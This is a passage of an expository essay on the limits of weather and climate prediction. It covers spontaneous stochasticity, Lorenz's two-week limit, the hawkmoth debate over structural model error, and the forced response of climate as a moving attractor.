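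These results don't settle Lorenz's claim, because they concern flows that mathematicians designed to blow up, whereas his claim concerns ordinary turbulence. Such a flow also has only one possible course until it blows up. *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation* (2026) treats a different equation, in which a singularity that forms from a smooth start can lead to more than one future. It is unknown whether the same holds for Navier–Stokes. *Mathematicians prove forced Navier-Stokes solutions are not unique in the Leray-Hopf class* describes an earlier proof by Albritton, Brué and Colombo that two different flows can start from rest under the same force, but the force in their proof is itself singular at the starting moment.

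### Spontaneous stochasticity

Physicists have approached the question from the other side, by asking what happens as viscosity becomes weaker and weaker. The clearest case goes back to 1926, when the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied how balloons drift apart in turbulent air. Eddies about as wide as the distance r between two balloons do most of the work of separating them, and their speed is proportional to r^(1/3). This gives

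dr/dt = c r^(1/3),  so  r(t) = (r₀^(2/3) + (2/3)ct)^(3/2)

where c is a constant and r₀ is the starting distance. If r₀ is zero, the formula still gives a growing distance, (2ct/3)^(3/2). Two balloons released from the same point drift apart. But a distance that stays zero for ever also solves the equation, so the starting point does not fix the outcome.

In real air, viscosity smooths the flow at the smallest scales, which restores a single solution, but the random motion of molecules still pushes the balloons apart. If viscosity and this random motion both shrink towards zero, with the random motion shrinking slowly enough, the balloons' separation remains random, and its spread no longer depends on the strength of the random motion. Mathematicians have proved this effect, called spontaneous stochasticity, for particles in a simplified model of turbulence.

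The wind itself may behave in the same way. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues tested this in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), using a shell model, which represents each band of eddy sizes by one number and does not track where the eddies are. Thermal noise, the random motion of molecules, was enough to make the largest scales unpredictable within a few of their turnover times. Valadão and colleagues ran pairs of shell models from identical starting states but with different thermal noise. The difference within each pair grew very fast while it was tiny, then at the slower rate ε/δ². They estimate that the noise reaches eddies of a given size in about one turnover time of those eddies, and that the stage of very fast growth adds almost nothing to that time.

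A shell model is much simpler than the atmosphere. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated the effect in the full three-dimensional equations, even numerically. It used a lattice whose points lie further and further apart in wavenumber, which covers a huge range of scales with little computation but also simplifies the flow. Bandak and colleagues describe their result for real turbulence as a conjecture.

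Palmer argues that if the unresolved eddies do not have one definite effect on the resolved flow, no fixed formula can represent them consistently, so models need stochastic parameterisation. The memory and noise terms in the Mori–Zwanzig equation also support this conclusion, so it does not depend on the limit being strictly fixed.

### Butterflies, flat flows and large-scale errors

Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction turns motion at the scale of a wingbeat into heat long before it can affect a storm. Palmer (2024), in a reply also titled *Butterfly effects*, says that their model is plausible but heuristic, that no rigorous proof or disproof of the real butterfly effect exists, and that large weather systems may be sensitive even to the motions of single molecules. He bases the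 last point on shell-model work by Bandak and colleagues, which is also heuristic.

Valadão and colleagues put the dispute to a test by adding a tiny disturbance to their shell model at a scale where viscosity dominates. The disturbance first shrank, by several orders of magnitude if the scale was small enough, and reached its minimum after about 8.5 turnover times of the smallest surviving eddies. It then grew exponentially. When they included thermal noise, the disturbance stopped shrinking at the level of the noise. Pielke and colleagues are therefore probably right that the effect of a butterfly's flap fades until it can't be distinguished from the random motion of molecules. This does not lengthen the forecast range, though, because that random motion causes the same loss of predictability on its own.

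A more technical objection concerns Lorenz's choice of equations. His 1969 model used the equation for two-dimensional flow, in which air moves only horizontally, but he emphasised results for a k^(−5/3) spectrum. At the scale of large weather systems, theory and observation both favour k^(−3), for which the sum has no limit. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, set out this problem and extended the model to equations for which a k^(−5/3) spectrum is natural. Those equations describe flow driven by temperature differences along a boundary, and they do have a finite limit. Whether there is a limit depends on the slope of the spectrum, so Lorenz's argument still holds, but it relies on the smaller scales, where the atmosphere does follow k^(−5/3).

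*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) departs further from Lorenz. In two-dimensional flow without viscosity, interactions among very many small motions can make the large-scale motion more predictable, so more small motions do not always mean a shorter forecast range. This applies to the atmosphere only as far as the air behaves like a flat sheet, which it does roughly at the scale of large weather systems and hardly at all inside a thunderstorm.

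Durran and Gingrich (2014) raise the objection with the most practical weight. They accept the 5/3 law for scales of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres but doubt that small eddies are usually what limits forecasts. In a flow that obeys this law, an error of a given absolute size does about the same harm whichever scale it starts in. Large motions carry much more energy than small ones, so a tiny percentage error in a large motion can match a total error in a small one. Wind speed varies as the cube root of a motion's size, so being completely wrong about eddies 10 metres wide is equivalent to an error of about 5 per cent in motions 100 kilometres wide. No observing network measures the large motions perfectly, so forecasts start with large-scale errors that did not spread from small eddies.

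Durran and Gingrich compared their turbulence model with ensemble forecasts of two winter storms. The model estimated error growth well, and the forecasts' starting states differed most at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that large-scale errors may often limit regional weather forecasts. This concerns practical predictability, which is how far ahead we can forecast with the data and models we have. It does not refute Lorenz's claim about intrinsic predictability, which is how far ahead we could forecast if both were nearly perfect. But it means that forecasters who want a longer range today should first improve their estimates of the large-scale flow, and that they are not yet close enough to Lorenz's limit for it to constrain them directly.

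### Where the two weeks came from

The rule that nobody can forecast daily weather more than about two weeks ahead is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper, though writers often credit that paper with it. Meteorologists in the 1960s based the rule on the Mintz–Arakawa model, an early global model in which small errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error one-eighth of its maximum size would reach the maximum after three doublings, or 15 days, if its growth did not slow. The theory of a fixed limit depends on errors growing rapidly in small eddies, which the model could not represent because its cells were hundreds of kilometres wide.

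Lorenz reached a similar figure in 1969 by a different method. He calculated how errors spread to larger scales from eddies about 38 metres wide, and found a limit of slightly more than two weeks for the largest patterns and about an hour for individual clouds. Including smaller eddies would have added almost nothing, because their terms in the sum are so small.

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, combined the two approaches by assuming perfect knowledge of the large scales and errors only in the small ones. Within a fraction of a day, the small-scale errors would reach their maximum size. After a day or so, they would cause errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind at larger scales, and these would then double every three days. Four doublings would bring the wind error to 16 metres per second around day 13. Growth slows as errors become large, so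 Lorenz put the absolute limit at "a few weeks".

All of these figures depend on how fast errors grow in some model. Lorenz (1982) pointed out that his argument from the lack of repetition does not determine how soon the uncertainty becomes large, so most estimates came from running models from two or more similar starting states. Errors doubled in four days in his simple models, and in two to four days in the large global models of the early 1970s. He also warned that those global models poorly represented the smallest motions, where errors grow fastest. By contrast, researchers have recently reported skill at 30 days in learned weather models (neural networks trained on past weather data) run from optimised starting states.

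## What small errors in a model's equations can do

Running one model from similar starting states gives an estimate of the forecast limit that leaves out any errors in the equations, because every run uses the same equations. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue that these errors are the more serious problem, because an ensemble can allow for an uncertain starting state but not for a wrong equation. They belong to a group of philosophers and statisticians centred on the London School of Economics. Their main evidence is a thought experiment about fish.

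### The Demon's apprentices

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now called Laplace's Demon, that knows every law of nature and the exact state of everything, and so can compute the whole future. Frigg and colleagues give the Demon two apprentices with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but can measure the present only approximately. The Freshman Apprentice has the same measurements but slightly wrong equations.

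They have to forecast the fish in a pond from week to week. The state x is the density of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. The Freshman uses the logistic map, so his forecast for next week, v, is

v = 4x(1 − x)

The pond really follows a quartic equation, which contains x³ and x⁴ as well. Written in terms of v, it takes the Freshman's forecast and lowers it a little:

next week's x = v − (ε/5)v(1 − v)

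The constant ε sets how far the true equation is from the model. With ε = 0.1, the value Frigg and colleagues use, the two equations never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week, and their graphs almost coincide. But replacing the 4 in the Freshman's equation with another number never produces the true equation, so the error in his model is structural.

Suppose that the density starts at exactly 0.2 and both apprentices know it:

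| Week | Freshman's forecast | True density | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.272 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.660 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 | 0.256 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 | 0.529 |

Each week the model adds a tiny error, and the map doubles the existing error on average. By week eight the forecast is useless, although the Freshman began with perfect data.

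With imperfect data, both apprentices run an ensemble. They take 1,024 starting values close to the true one and run them all forward. The share that lands in each of 32 equal bins between 0 and 1 gives the probability for that bin. The Senior's forecast becomes less precise over time, but she continues to give the true density a good probability. The Freshman's distribution overlaps hers fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then he gives high probabilities to densities that do not occur and almost no probability to the one that does.

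Frigg and colleagues repeated this with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions, in case the first was unlucky. They compared each pair of forecasts by relative entropy, the sum over all bins of

p_F ln(p_F / p_T)

where p_F is the Freshman's probability for the bin and p_T the Senior's. The sum is zero when the forecasts are identical, and with this ensemble it can reach about 10.4. The original pair scored 8.23 at week eight. Among the 2,048 pairs, the Freshman's forecast was in line with the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases, and almost half scored 7 or more.

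The Freshman's forecasts still look good at four weeks, so he opens a casino and takes bets on which bin the density will be in four weeks ahead. He sets the odds from his forecast probabilities, so a winning £1 bet on a bin he gives a 1-in-20 chance returns £20. Nine gamblers who know nothing about fish start with £1,000 each. Each keeps betting a tenth of his money on bins within one range of probabilities, such as those between 1/8 and 1/16. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least ten times the money they started with, and two are broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and tried all 2,048 starting distributions. Most casinos went bust within a few rounds, and the last one went bust after 40.

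The gamblers know nothing the Freshman doesn't, but his errors still favour them as a group. If he gives a bin a 1 in 20 chance when the true chance is 1 in 10, every pound staked on it returns £2 on average. Gamblers who happen to bet on bins whose chances he underestimates see their money grow at a compound rate, while those who bet on bins whose chances he overestimates can each lose only the £1,000 they brought.

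### The hawkmoth effect and its proposed remedies

Frigg and colleagues conclude that chaos rules out exact forecasts but still allows good probability forecasts, whereas even a slight structural error in a nonlinear model can ruin both. They call this the hawkmoth effect. Erica Thompson, who coined the name, wanted an insect from the same order as the butterfly but better camouflaged.

Frigg and colleagues object to the obvious remedy of using many models and giving each a probability of being right. Nobody can define the set of all possible models or say how to distribute probability over it, and the models scientists can sample need not include the true one. They suggest that the Freshman shorten his odds instead. Two gamblers still beat him if he treats no event as less likely than 1 in 20, one does if the minimum is 1 in 10, and none do if it is 1 in 5. His numbers are then no longer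 probabilities, because he may rate an event at 0.95 and its opposite at 0.2, which add up to more than 1. Frigg and colleagues accept this, arguing that someone who knows a model is wrong is not justified in drawing exact probabilities from it.

Weather forecasters have made more progress by varying the model in their ensembles than this argument suggests. They needed only enough variation to increase the spread of the forecasts to the size of the errors, which they could check against past forecasts, so they did not have to list every possible model.

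The Freshman could do something similar. A cloud of points that doubles in width every week grows 256-fold in eight weeks, yet his still missed the true outcome. His 1,024 points must therefore have started no more than a few thousandths apart, which allowed for little beyond measurement error. If he had widened the cloud by 0.005 on each side to allow for the error in his equation, his eight-week forecast would have covered nearly every possible density. The forecast would have contained little information, but it would not have been misleading, and the casino would have offered no eight-week bets worth taking.

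### What the theorems cover

To show that the pond is not a special case, Frigg and colleagues turn to the mathematics of structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves its overall pattern of motion the same. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, gives the exact meaning of "the same". Two maps f and g are topologically conjugate if some function h pairs every state of one system with exactly one state of the other, is continuous in both directions and satisfies

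h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every x

This means that taking a step in the first system and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then taking a step in the second. If f and g are conjugate and the trajectories of f are drawn on a rubber sheet, stretching the sheet without tearing it can turn them into the trajectories of g. A pendulum without friction is not structurally stable. Its trajectories are closed loops because it swings for ever, but the slightest friction makes every swing die away and turns the loops into spirals, which stretching cannot do.

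Most continuously changing systems with only two variables are structurally stable. Building on 1937 work by Andronov and Pontryagin, Peixoto proved in 1962 that an arbitrarily small change can make any flow on a large class of surfaces stable. But such flows cannot be chaotic. In 1966 Stephen Smale found a family of four-dimensional systems that are all structurally unstable and remain so after small changes. Mañé in 1988 and Hayashi in 1997 completed proofs that identify the stable systems. Roughly, wherever a stable system keeps returning, small gaps between its trajectories must stretch or shrink at a steady rate in every direction except along the motion. The stretching and shrinking directions must also cross cleanly. Nobody can check these conditions for a climate model with millions of variables.

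Frigg and colleagues infer that modellers should assume their models are structurally unstable until someone shows otherwise. They also argue from shadowing, where a model trajectory stays within measurement error of the observations of a real system. In 2004 Judd and Smith argued that if the model's dynamics differ from the system's, no state of the model has a trajectory consistent with the observations. From these results, Frigg and colleagues expect probability forecasts from the two sets of equations to diverge, but they admit that this last step is a plausibility argument and that they know of no rigorous proof.

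Their own pond example does not fit the theory well. The true equation and the model both have one-humped graphs that rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0, and neither has a cycle that attracts nearby states. A standard theorem about one-humped maps implies that the two are conjugate. The Freshman's forecasts therefore go badly wrong even though his model has the same overall pattern of motion as the pond.

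The pond's history also has a shadow in his model. In the coordinates that turn the logistic map into the tent map, the true equation and the model, started from the same state, differ by at most about 0.003 after a week. Working backwards through the tent map halves every distance, so the discrepancies one, two and three weeks ahead are multiplied by a half, a quarter and an eighth, and the total never exceeds 0.003. In terms of fish density, every true history has a model history that stays within 0.005 of it for ever. An observer who can measure density only to within 0.01 would never find the model inconsistent with the data. But the shadow starts from a slightly different density than the true history, and the Freshman would have to know the pond's future to find that density.

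Shadowing therefore makes a model useful for explaining the past, when the observations are already in, but does not make its forecasts reliable. A model whose forecast fails may still provide a good explanation of what happened.

### The critics

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that errors in a model's form can matter more than errors in the starting state. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble predicted very accurately that it would reach New York, while the American ensemble predicted it would go out to sea. The two models differed only a little in structure. Nabergall and colleagues hold that structural error is the main source of error growth in weather forecasts, since the forecasts could not otherwise have improved as fast as they have. But they deny that any theorem shows that this is usual in nonlinear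 models.

Their main objection is that a lack of structural stability is a much weaker condition than chaos. In a chaotic system, almost every nearby starting state ends up far away, and the gap grows exponentially. A system fails to be structurally stable if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains even one model with a different pattern of motion. That model may take a very long time to produce a noticeably different forecast. For example, a trace of friction changes a pendulum's ultimate fate but barely affects its next few swings. Astronomers have also predicted the planets' motions very accurately without a proof that the solar system is stable. These cases, and the pond, where forecasts fail although the two maps are conjugate, show that structural stability is a poor test of whether a model can forecast.

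Nabergall and colleagues also object to reading Smale's theorem as a statement about most models. Such a statement requires a way to measure what share of all models a given set makes up, and no natural one exists. Mathematicians have another notion of a typical case, based on closeness, but closeness does not determine share. The fractions, for example, lie arbitrarily close to every number on the line yet take up none of its length. Frigg and colleagues rely on the same lack of a measure when they reject averaging over all possible models. Without a way to assign probabilities to sets of models, mathematics alone cannot show that a randomly chosen model is likely to be badly sensitive or likely to be safe.

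They also note that the theorems of Smale and his successors concern maps that can be run backwards. The logistic map can't be, because it sends both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.84. If maps that can't be run backwards are included, even the rule "always go to the same number" counts as unstable, though it is easy to forecast.

Nabergall and colleagues are less convincing when they call the Demon's equation contrived, because the failure at week eight does not depend on an unusual choice of quartic. The map doubles existing errors whatever caused them, so an ordinary error in the constant will do similar damage. They are right that a small one-step error is an easy standard to meet. Any bounded function can be multiplied by a small enough number and added to an equation, and the new equation will count as close to the old one. Some of these nearby equations will behave very differently from the original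 and others will stay close for ever, so they ask why anyone should expect the errors in real climate models to resemble the pond's.

*Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability*, a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, summarises an experiment in which the truth and the model are both logistic maps and only the constant can differ. Better measurements extend the forecast range without limit if the model's constant is exactly right, but if it is even slightly wrong, the range stops growing once the starting error is small enough. The larger the error in the constant, the shorter the maximum range.

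The horizon formula for chaotic systems explains why model error limits how far ahead a model can forecast. A model that is wrong by m after its first step in effect starts with an error of m, so better measurements cannot extend the horizon much beyond (1/λ) ln(tolerance / m), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. With m = 0.005, a tolerance of 0.1 and errors that double every step, this is about four steps. Making the model ten times more accurate would add about 3.3 steps, the same gain as measuring ten times more precisely with a perfect model.

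NOAA reports that small changes to a model's equations and small changes to its starting state affect the forecast limit in similar ways. This supports Frigg and colleagues' warning that better data cannot make up for a flawed model. But it weakens their claim that structural error is a different and deeper kind of problem, because ordinary chaos amplifies both kinds of error in the pond example.

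### From the pond to the climate

Goodwin and Winsberg, in *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), treat the whole case as an argument by analogy from the pond to climate models and other predictive models. Such an argument is only as strong as the resemblance, so they look for differences that affect what one may conclude. One difference is that the Freshman's casino takes bets on the density in a particular week, whereas people who use climate projections mostly ask about averages over decades.

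Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, thinks that both sides have argued about the wrong thing. Whether a forecast is good enough depends on the time span and precision someone needs, and knowing whether the system resembles a chaotic one does not settle that. The solar system is chaotic, but its errors take about five million years to grow by a factor of e, so chaos hardly affects a forecast for next year. Frigg and two co-authors had compared using flawed climate models to predicting Mercury's path with Newton's laws, which are slightly wrong. Dethier replies that after a hundred years Newton's laws misplace Mercury by only about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width, which hardly anyone needs to worry about. Conversely, a model whose errors never grow can still be useless if they are too large from the start.

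He proposes to ask instead whether a conclusion is "safe", meaning that it would still hold if the assumptions were changed in any way the evidence allows. Kepler held that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and from this one can derive that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If the Sun were at the centre of the ellipse, the same calculation would make the force grow in proportion to the distance. For a nearly circular orbit the two ellipses look almost identical, and seventeenth-century astronomers could barely distinguish them with their instruments. The derivation was therefore unsafe, although it happened to reach the right law. The vaguer conclusion that the force depends in some way on distance would have been safe.

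Climate scientists already know from testing their models that some results, especially local ones, change a great deal from model to model. Dethier reads Frigg and colleagues' argument as a possible explanation, which is that the models are sensitive to small errors in their equations. This sensitivity gives a reason to doubt that the next generation of models will fix the problem, but it does not justify less trust in results that the tests support. Dethier does not claim that the explanation is correct, only that it is the most defensible version of the argument. It also fits a passage in which Frigg and colleagues say that the difficulty depends on how detailed a prediction is. The Freshman can safely predict that the density will stay between 0 and 1, but not which bin it will be in eight weeks from now.

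Lam takes a position between the two camps. He agrees that structural stability is too strict a requirement, since it might disqualify most climate models, and that Smale's theorem leaves room for whole classes of stable ones. But he thinks the critics go too far when they treat differences in the pattern of motion as irrelevant to forecasts. If a small error gives a model a different attractor from the real system's, its long-run behaviour will be wrong, and we can see that this matters without measuring how fast the error grows. He asks modellers to show that their particular projections hold up under small changes to the model. This is a weaker demand than Frigg and colleagues made in 2014, and modellers can at least begin to meet it by changing the parts of a model they trust least and running it again. However, they can only try changes they have thought of, which may not include the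 error that matters.

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith maintain that the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well it can supply probabilities fit for decisions. In 2014 they had written that the slightest structural error compromises any nonlinear model's ability to supply such probabilities. The newer, conditional claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how many working models it applies to and how soon the limit takes effect in each.

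### The long run

When Frigg and colleagues ran their ensembles for longer, the Freshman's and Senior's distributions looked alike again by weeks 16 and 32. Both had spread out until they resembled the long-run distribution of the logistic map, which shows how much time the density spends in each bin over many years. The Freshman could therefore argue that, despite what happened around week eight, his model is good enough for someone who only wants to know how often the pond will be crowded in the distant future.

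This works for the pond, but not always. If the 4 in the logistic map is changed to 3.82, the density wanders irregularly over a wide range. With 3.83, it settles into a repeating cycle of three values, near 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. The two equations never differ by more than 0.0025 in a single step, half of the Freshman's error, but their long-run distributions are very different. A modeller who used 3.82 when the true value was 3.83 would get both next month's densities and the long-run averages wrong.

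Sometimes the long-run distribution cannot be calculated at all. Rojas and Yampolsky (2019), in *How to lose at Monte Carlo*, proved that for some values of the constant between 0 and 4, almost every starting point of the logistic map leads to the same long-run distribution, but no computer program can calculate it. Running an ensemble cannot find this distribution, even with the exact equation. *Ulam meets Turing* (2025) extends the result to programs that can run the map as a black box. Such cases may be very rare, and the paper leaves open how common they are in systems with more variables and whether anyone would encounter one in practice.

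Frigg and colleagues have a stronger reply for the climate. Forecasts for the pond can settle into a fixed long-run distribution because the pond's equation never changes, but the climate has no fixed distribution while greenhouse gases are rising. A model that reproduces past statistics may still respond wrongly to that rise, as Falasca's comparison of models with different parameterisations showed.

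Toy models are most useful in this debate as counterexamples. Frigg and colleagues set out to refute the belief that a model close to the truth always gives forecasts close to the truth, and a single pond is enough to do that. The pair 3.82 and 3.83 likewise refutes the belief that long-run averages are always safe. But a counterexample doesn't show how often or how soon such failures happen in a system built differently. The pond, unlike the atmosphere, has one variable and a single average rate of error growth. Forecasters can also compare their forecasts with what happened, which the Freshman never does. His one-week forecast is too high in almost every week, by an amount that depends in a simple way on the forecast itself. If he could measure the density to a thousandth, a few dozen comparisons would show him the pattern and let him correct his equation. Weather services make such comparisons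 every day, but the errors they find depend on the whole state of the atmosphere and are much harder to remove. Climate modellers, whose projections run for decades, have far fewer chances to find errors in their equations.

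## Why climate may be projected when weather cannot be forecast

Daily weather forecasts lose their skill after a few weeks at most, yet governments plan with climate projections that run to 2100. These projections may be right because climate is the statistics of weather, such as the average winter temperature over thirty years, and statistics can be predictable when the order of events is not. In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two ways of predicting these statistics.

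Lorenz's "climatic prediction of the first kind" starts from the present state and predicts how the statistics will change over time, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. Its range depends on how slowly large errors approach their maximum, not on how fast tiny errors grow, so it relies on the slow parts of the climate system. For example, a patch of warm ocean can last for months, and if it favours rain, a forecaster can predict a wet season without predicting individual storms. Lorenz thought it conceivable that annual averages were predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

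Climatic prediction of the second kind estimates how the statistics of weather would differ under different external conditions, such as Lorenz's example of doubled carbon dioxide. It does not consider the order in which weather occurs. Climate projections are predictions of this kind. Lorenz thought of them as second best, because people want to know how the next century will differ from this one, and part of that difference would arise even if carbon dioxide did not change.

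He also noticed that a climate with a long memory is harder to project. If the present state of the ocean makes the next ten years mild, a ten-year model run from today will be mild whatever the carbon dioxide level, so it is a poor sample of the long-run statistics. The run has to last longer than the influence of its starting state.

Outside influences can have predictable effects on a chaotic system, as Slingo and Palmer show with Lorenz's convection equations. When a constant forcing is added, the state still jumps irregularly between the two wings of the attractor, but it spends more time on one of them. Even a weak forcing changes the share of time spent on each wing predictably. A stronger forcing may change the wings themselves, and Slingo and Palmer leave open whether the forcing from greenhouse gases is strong enough to do so.

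### A projection without weather

The simplest climate projection leaves weather out. The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating heat to space. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the loss, so the planet gains F more watts per square metre than it loses. As the surface warms, it radiates more. If each degree of warming raises the loss by B, the remaining imbalance after a warming of ΔT is

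N = F − BΔT

and warming stops when N reaches zero, at

ΔT = F / B

Climate scientists call F the forcing and B the feedback parameter, and the eventual warming is F/B. For doubled carbon dioxide, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) puts F at about 3.9 watts per square metre and gives a best estimate of 3 °C for the eventual warming. B is therefore 3.9/3, or about 1.3 watts per square metre per degree. The work is a chapter of the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

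The calculation works without weather because storms only move heat around, while the planet can lose heat only by radiation. Misplacing every storm on a given day hardly changes the planet's yearly heat loss. But B depends on the statistics of weather, above all on clouds. If only the temperature changed, B would be 3.2, according to the IPCC, and doubled carbon dioxide would cause only 1.2 °C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and clouds and ice change too. These feedbacks reduce B to 1.3.

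Clouds are the least certain feedback. Forster and colleagues estimate that changes in clouds lower B by 0.42, but the figure could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.94. If the other feedbacks stay the same, that range gives a warming of 2.1 to 5.0 °C. The uncertainty in the warming is lopsided because warming is inversely proportional to B, so the same error in B changes the warming more when B is small. This uncertainty comes largely from processes that climate models parameterise, so leaving out the weather does not remove the problem of unresolved scales.

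The result assumes that B is constant, whatever the level of warming and whichever regions warm most. Past warming provides a rough test. By 2019 human activity had added a forcing of 2.72 watts per square metre and warmed the planet by about 1.29 °C, and from 2006 to 2018 the planet was still gaining heat at 0.79 watts per square metre. The warming had therefore offset about 1.93 watts per square metre, which makes B about 1.5 and the warming for doubled carbon dioxide only 2.6 °C. Forster and colleagues expect feedbacks to amplify warming more in future, partly because the pattern of warming across regions will change and partly because B falls as the planet warms. An estimate that extends the past would therefore be too low.

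Another weakness is that researchers usually work out B from the warming that a model simulates or instruments record, so dividing F by B partly returns the warming they started with. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) avoids this circularity by deriving B from the average state of the present climate. The result is close to 3 °C, the figure that a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney gave in 1979, although published estimates still range from about 2 to 5 °C.

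### Climate as a moving attractor

Climate scientists often call weather an initial-value problem and climate a boundary-value problem, meaning that a weather forecast depends on the starting state and a climate projection on outside conditions. The blog post *What to expect when you're expecting a better climate model* says that initial conditions "provide the signal" in weather forecasts and "become the noise" in climate projections. This distinction would be accurate if outside conditions had stayed the same for thousands of years and allowed only one climate, but greenhouse gases are rising and the oceans take time to respond.

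The energy balance shows what changes. Let C be the heat needed to warm the planet's surface layer by one degree, let T be the warming so far, and let the forcing rise steadily by r each year. Then

C dT/dt = rt − BT

and the solution is

T(t) = (r/B)(t − τ) + Ae^(−t/τ),  where τ = C/B

The constant A depends on the starting temperature, and the term containing it shrinks over time. If water 100 metres deep covered the planet, τ would be about ten years, and only 5 per cent of any difference in starting temperature would remain after thirty years. All runs would end up on the same line, which always lags τ years behind the temperature that would balance the current forcing. This line is a moving attractor, and its position depends on past forcing as well as current outside conditions.

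In a chaotic model, the runs approach a moving set of states instead of a single trajectory. To define this set, mathematicians fix a date t, start an ensemble at an earlier date t₀, and see which states the runs approach at t as t₀ moves further into the past. Together, the sets for all dates form the pullback attractor, and the set at one date is the snapshot attractor. An ensemble started long enough ago also shows how probable each state is, which gives a definition of climate at a single moment. A shift in this probability distribution caused by an outside influence is the forced response. The spread within the distribution is internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate system produces by itself.

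Drótos, Bódai and Tél (2015), in *Probabilistic Concepts in a Changing Climate*, used a model that Lorenz published in 1984. It has three variables, one for the strength of the westerly winds and two for the large eddies that carry heat towards the pole. The temperature contrast between equator and pole drives the model and varies with the seasons. They ran the model from a million starting states, holding the average contrast constant for 100 years and then reducing it steadily for 150. After about five years, the distribution of the runs no longer depended on where they had started. At first, the snapshot attractor, which is the set of states the runs occupy at a given time, contained a separate island of states with very weak westerlies. The island had disappeared after a century of declining contrast.

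Averaging one run over thirty years, the usual practice, gave misleading results. In one run, the thirty-year average of the wind variable rose from 0.6 to 0.9 between years 50 and 90, although nothing outside the model had changed. The ensemble average stayed flat until the contrast began to fall. Running a full climate model a million times is not feasible, but Drótos and colleagues found that 100 runs of their model were enough to follow the average closely. Observers of the real climate have only one run.

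### How long the starting state matters

Five years is short because that model has no ocean. In *The Evolution of a Non-Autonomous Chaotic System Under Non-Periodic Forcing*, De Melo Viríssimo, Stainforth and Bröcker (2023) joined the same three equations to a two-variable model of the ocean's differences in temperature and salinity between high and low latitudes. They ran 1,001 copies from nearly identical states and compared their distribution each year with that of a 100,000-year run. The convergence time was the first year in which a statistical test detected no difference between the two distributions. It was 19 years for the westerly wind, 50 for ocean temperature and 90 for salinity. Coupling to a slow ocean therefore made the atmosphere take longer to converge as well.

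These numbers depend on the method. Fitting an exponential curve to the early decline of the differences gave 8, 26 and 38 years, about half as long as the times above. A larger ensemble can also make smaller differences detectable, which lengthens the measured time. The order of the variables did not change, however.

They then made the forcing rise for 100 years and tried eight different starting states for the ocean, each with its own ensemble of 1,001 runs. The convergence time now ranged from 14 to 34 years for ocean temperature and from 46 to 112 years for salinity. In one ensemble, the ocean temperature difference fell for several years while the forcing rose, but in an ensemble from a nearby state it rose from the beginning. Large changes in the starting salinity had little effect, but large changes in the starting temperature greatly altered the later course of salinity. Someone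 who knew the forcing exactly, but not the ocean's temperature, could have got even the direction of the first decade's change wrong.

Changing the forcing more slowly did not make the outcome simpler. With the same total rise spread over 400 years, one ensemble suddenly widened around year 120, when the ocean temperature variable dropped sharply in several runs, and narrowed again 40 to 50 years later. The slower change gave the runs time to reach states that they skipped when the forcing changed faster.

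De Melo Viríssimo and colleagues conclude that the pullback attractor is the wrong way to describe climate over the next few decades. The attractor includes every state the model could have reached, even those that today's observations rule out, so it exaggerates the uncertainty. They prefer to describe near-term climate by the states that are possible given what we know now.

Drótos and Bódai, in *On defining climate by means of an ensemble*, object that a climate defined by an ensemble can depend on how the ensemble is started, so two research groups using the same model and the same forcing could define different climates. They propose treating the slowest parts of the system as known from observations and running the ensemble until the rest no longer depends on its starting state. In a model with about 100,000 variables, 192 runs that started with only tiny differences in surface pressure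 took about forty years to match an ensemble started centuries earlier. The proposal requires a clear gap between the timescales of fast and slow processes. Studies of the ocean suggest that its deeper layers respond about ten times more slowly than its upper layers, which may or may not be enough. A drift in the deep ocean could also change a climate defined this way without any outside influence, so modellers would have to compare runs with and without the forcing to isolate the forced response.

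The two sides mostly disagree about the definition. Both accept that the ocean's starting state can affect climate for decades, and that over those decades climate is partly an initial-value problem. The starting state has little effect on the global average temperature but can have a large effect on rainfall in one region.

### One per cent errors in the parameters

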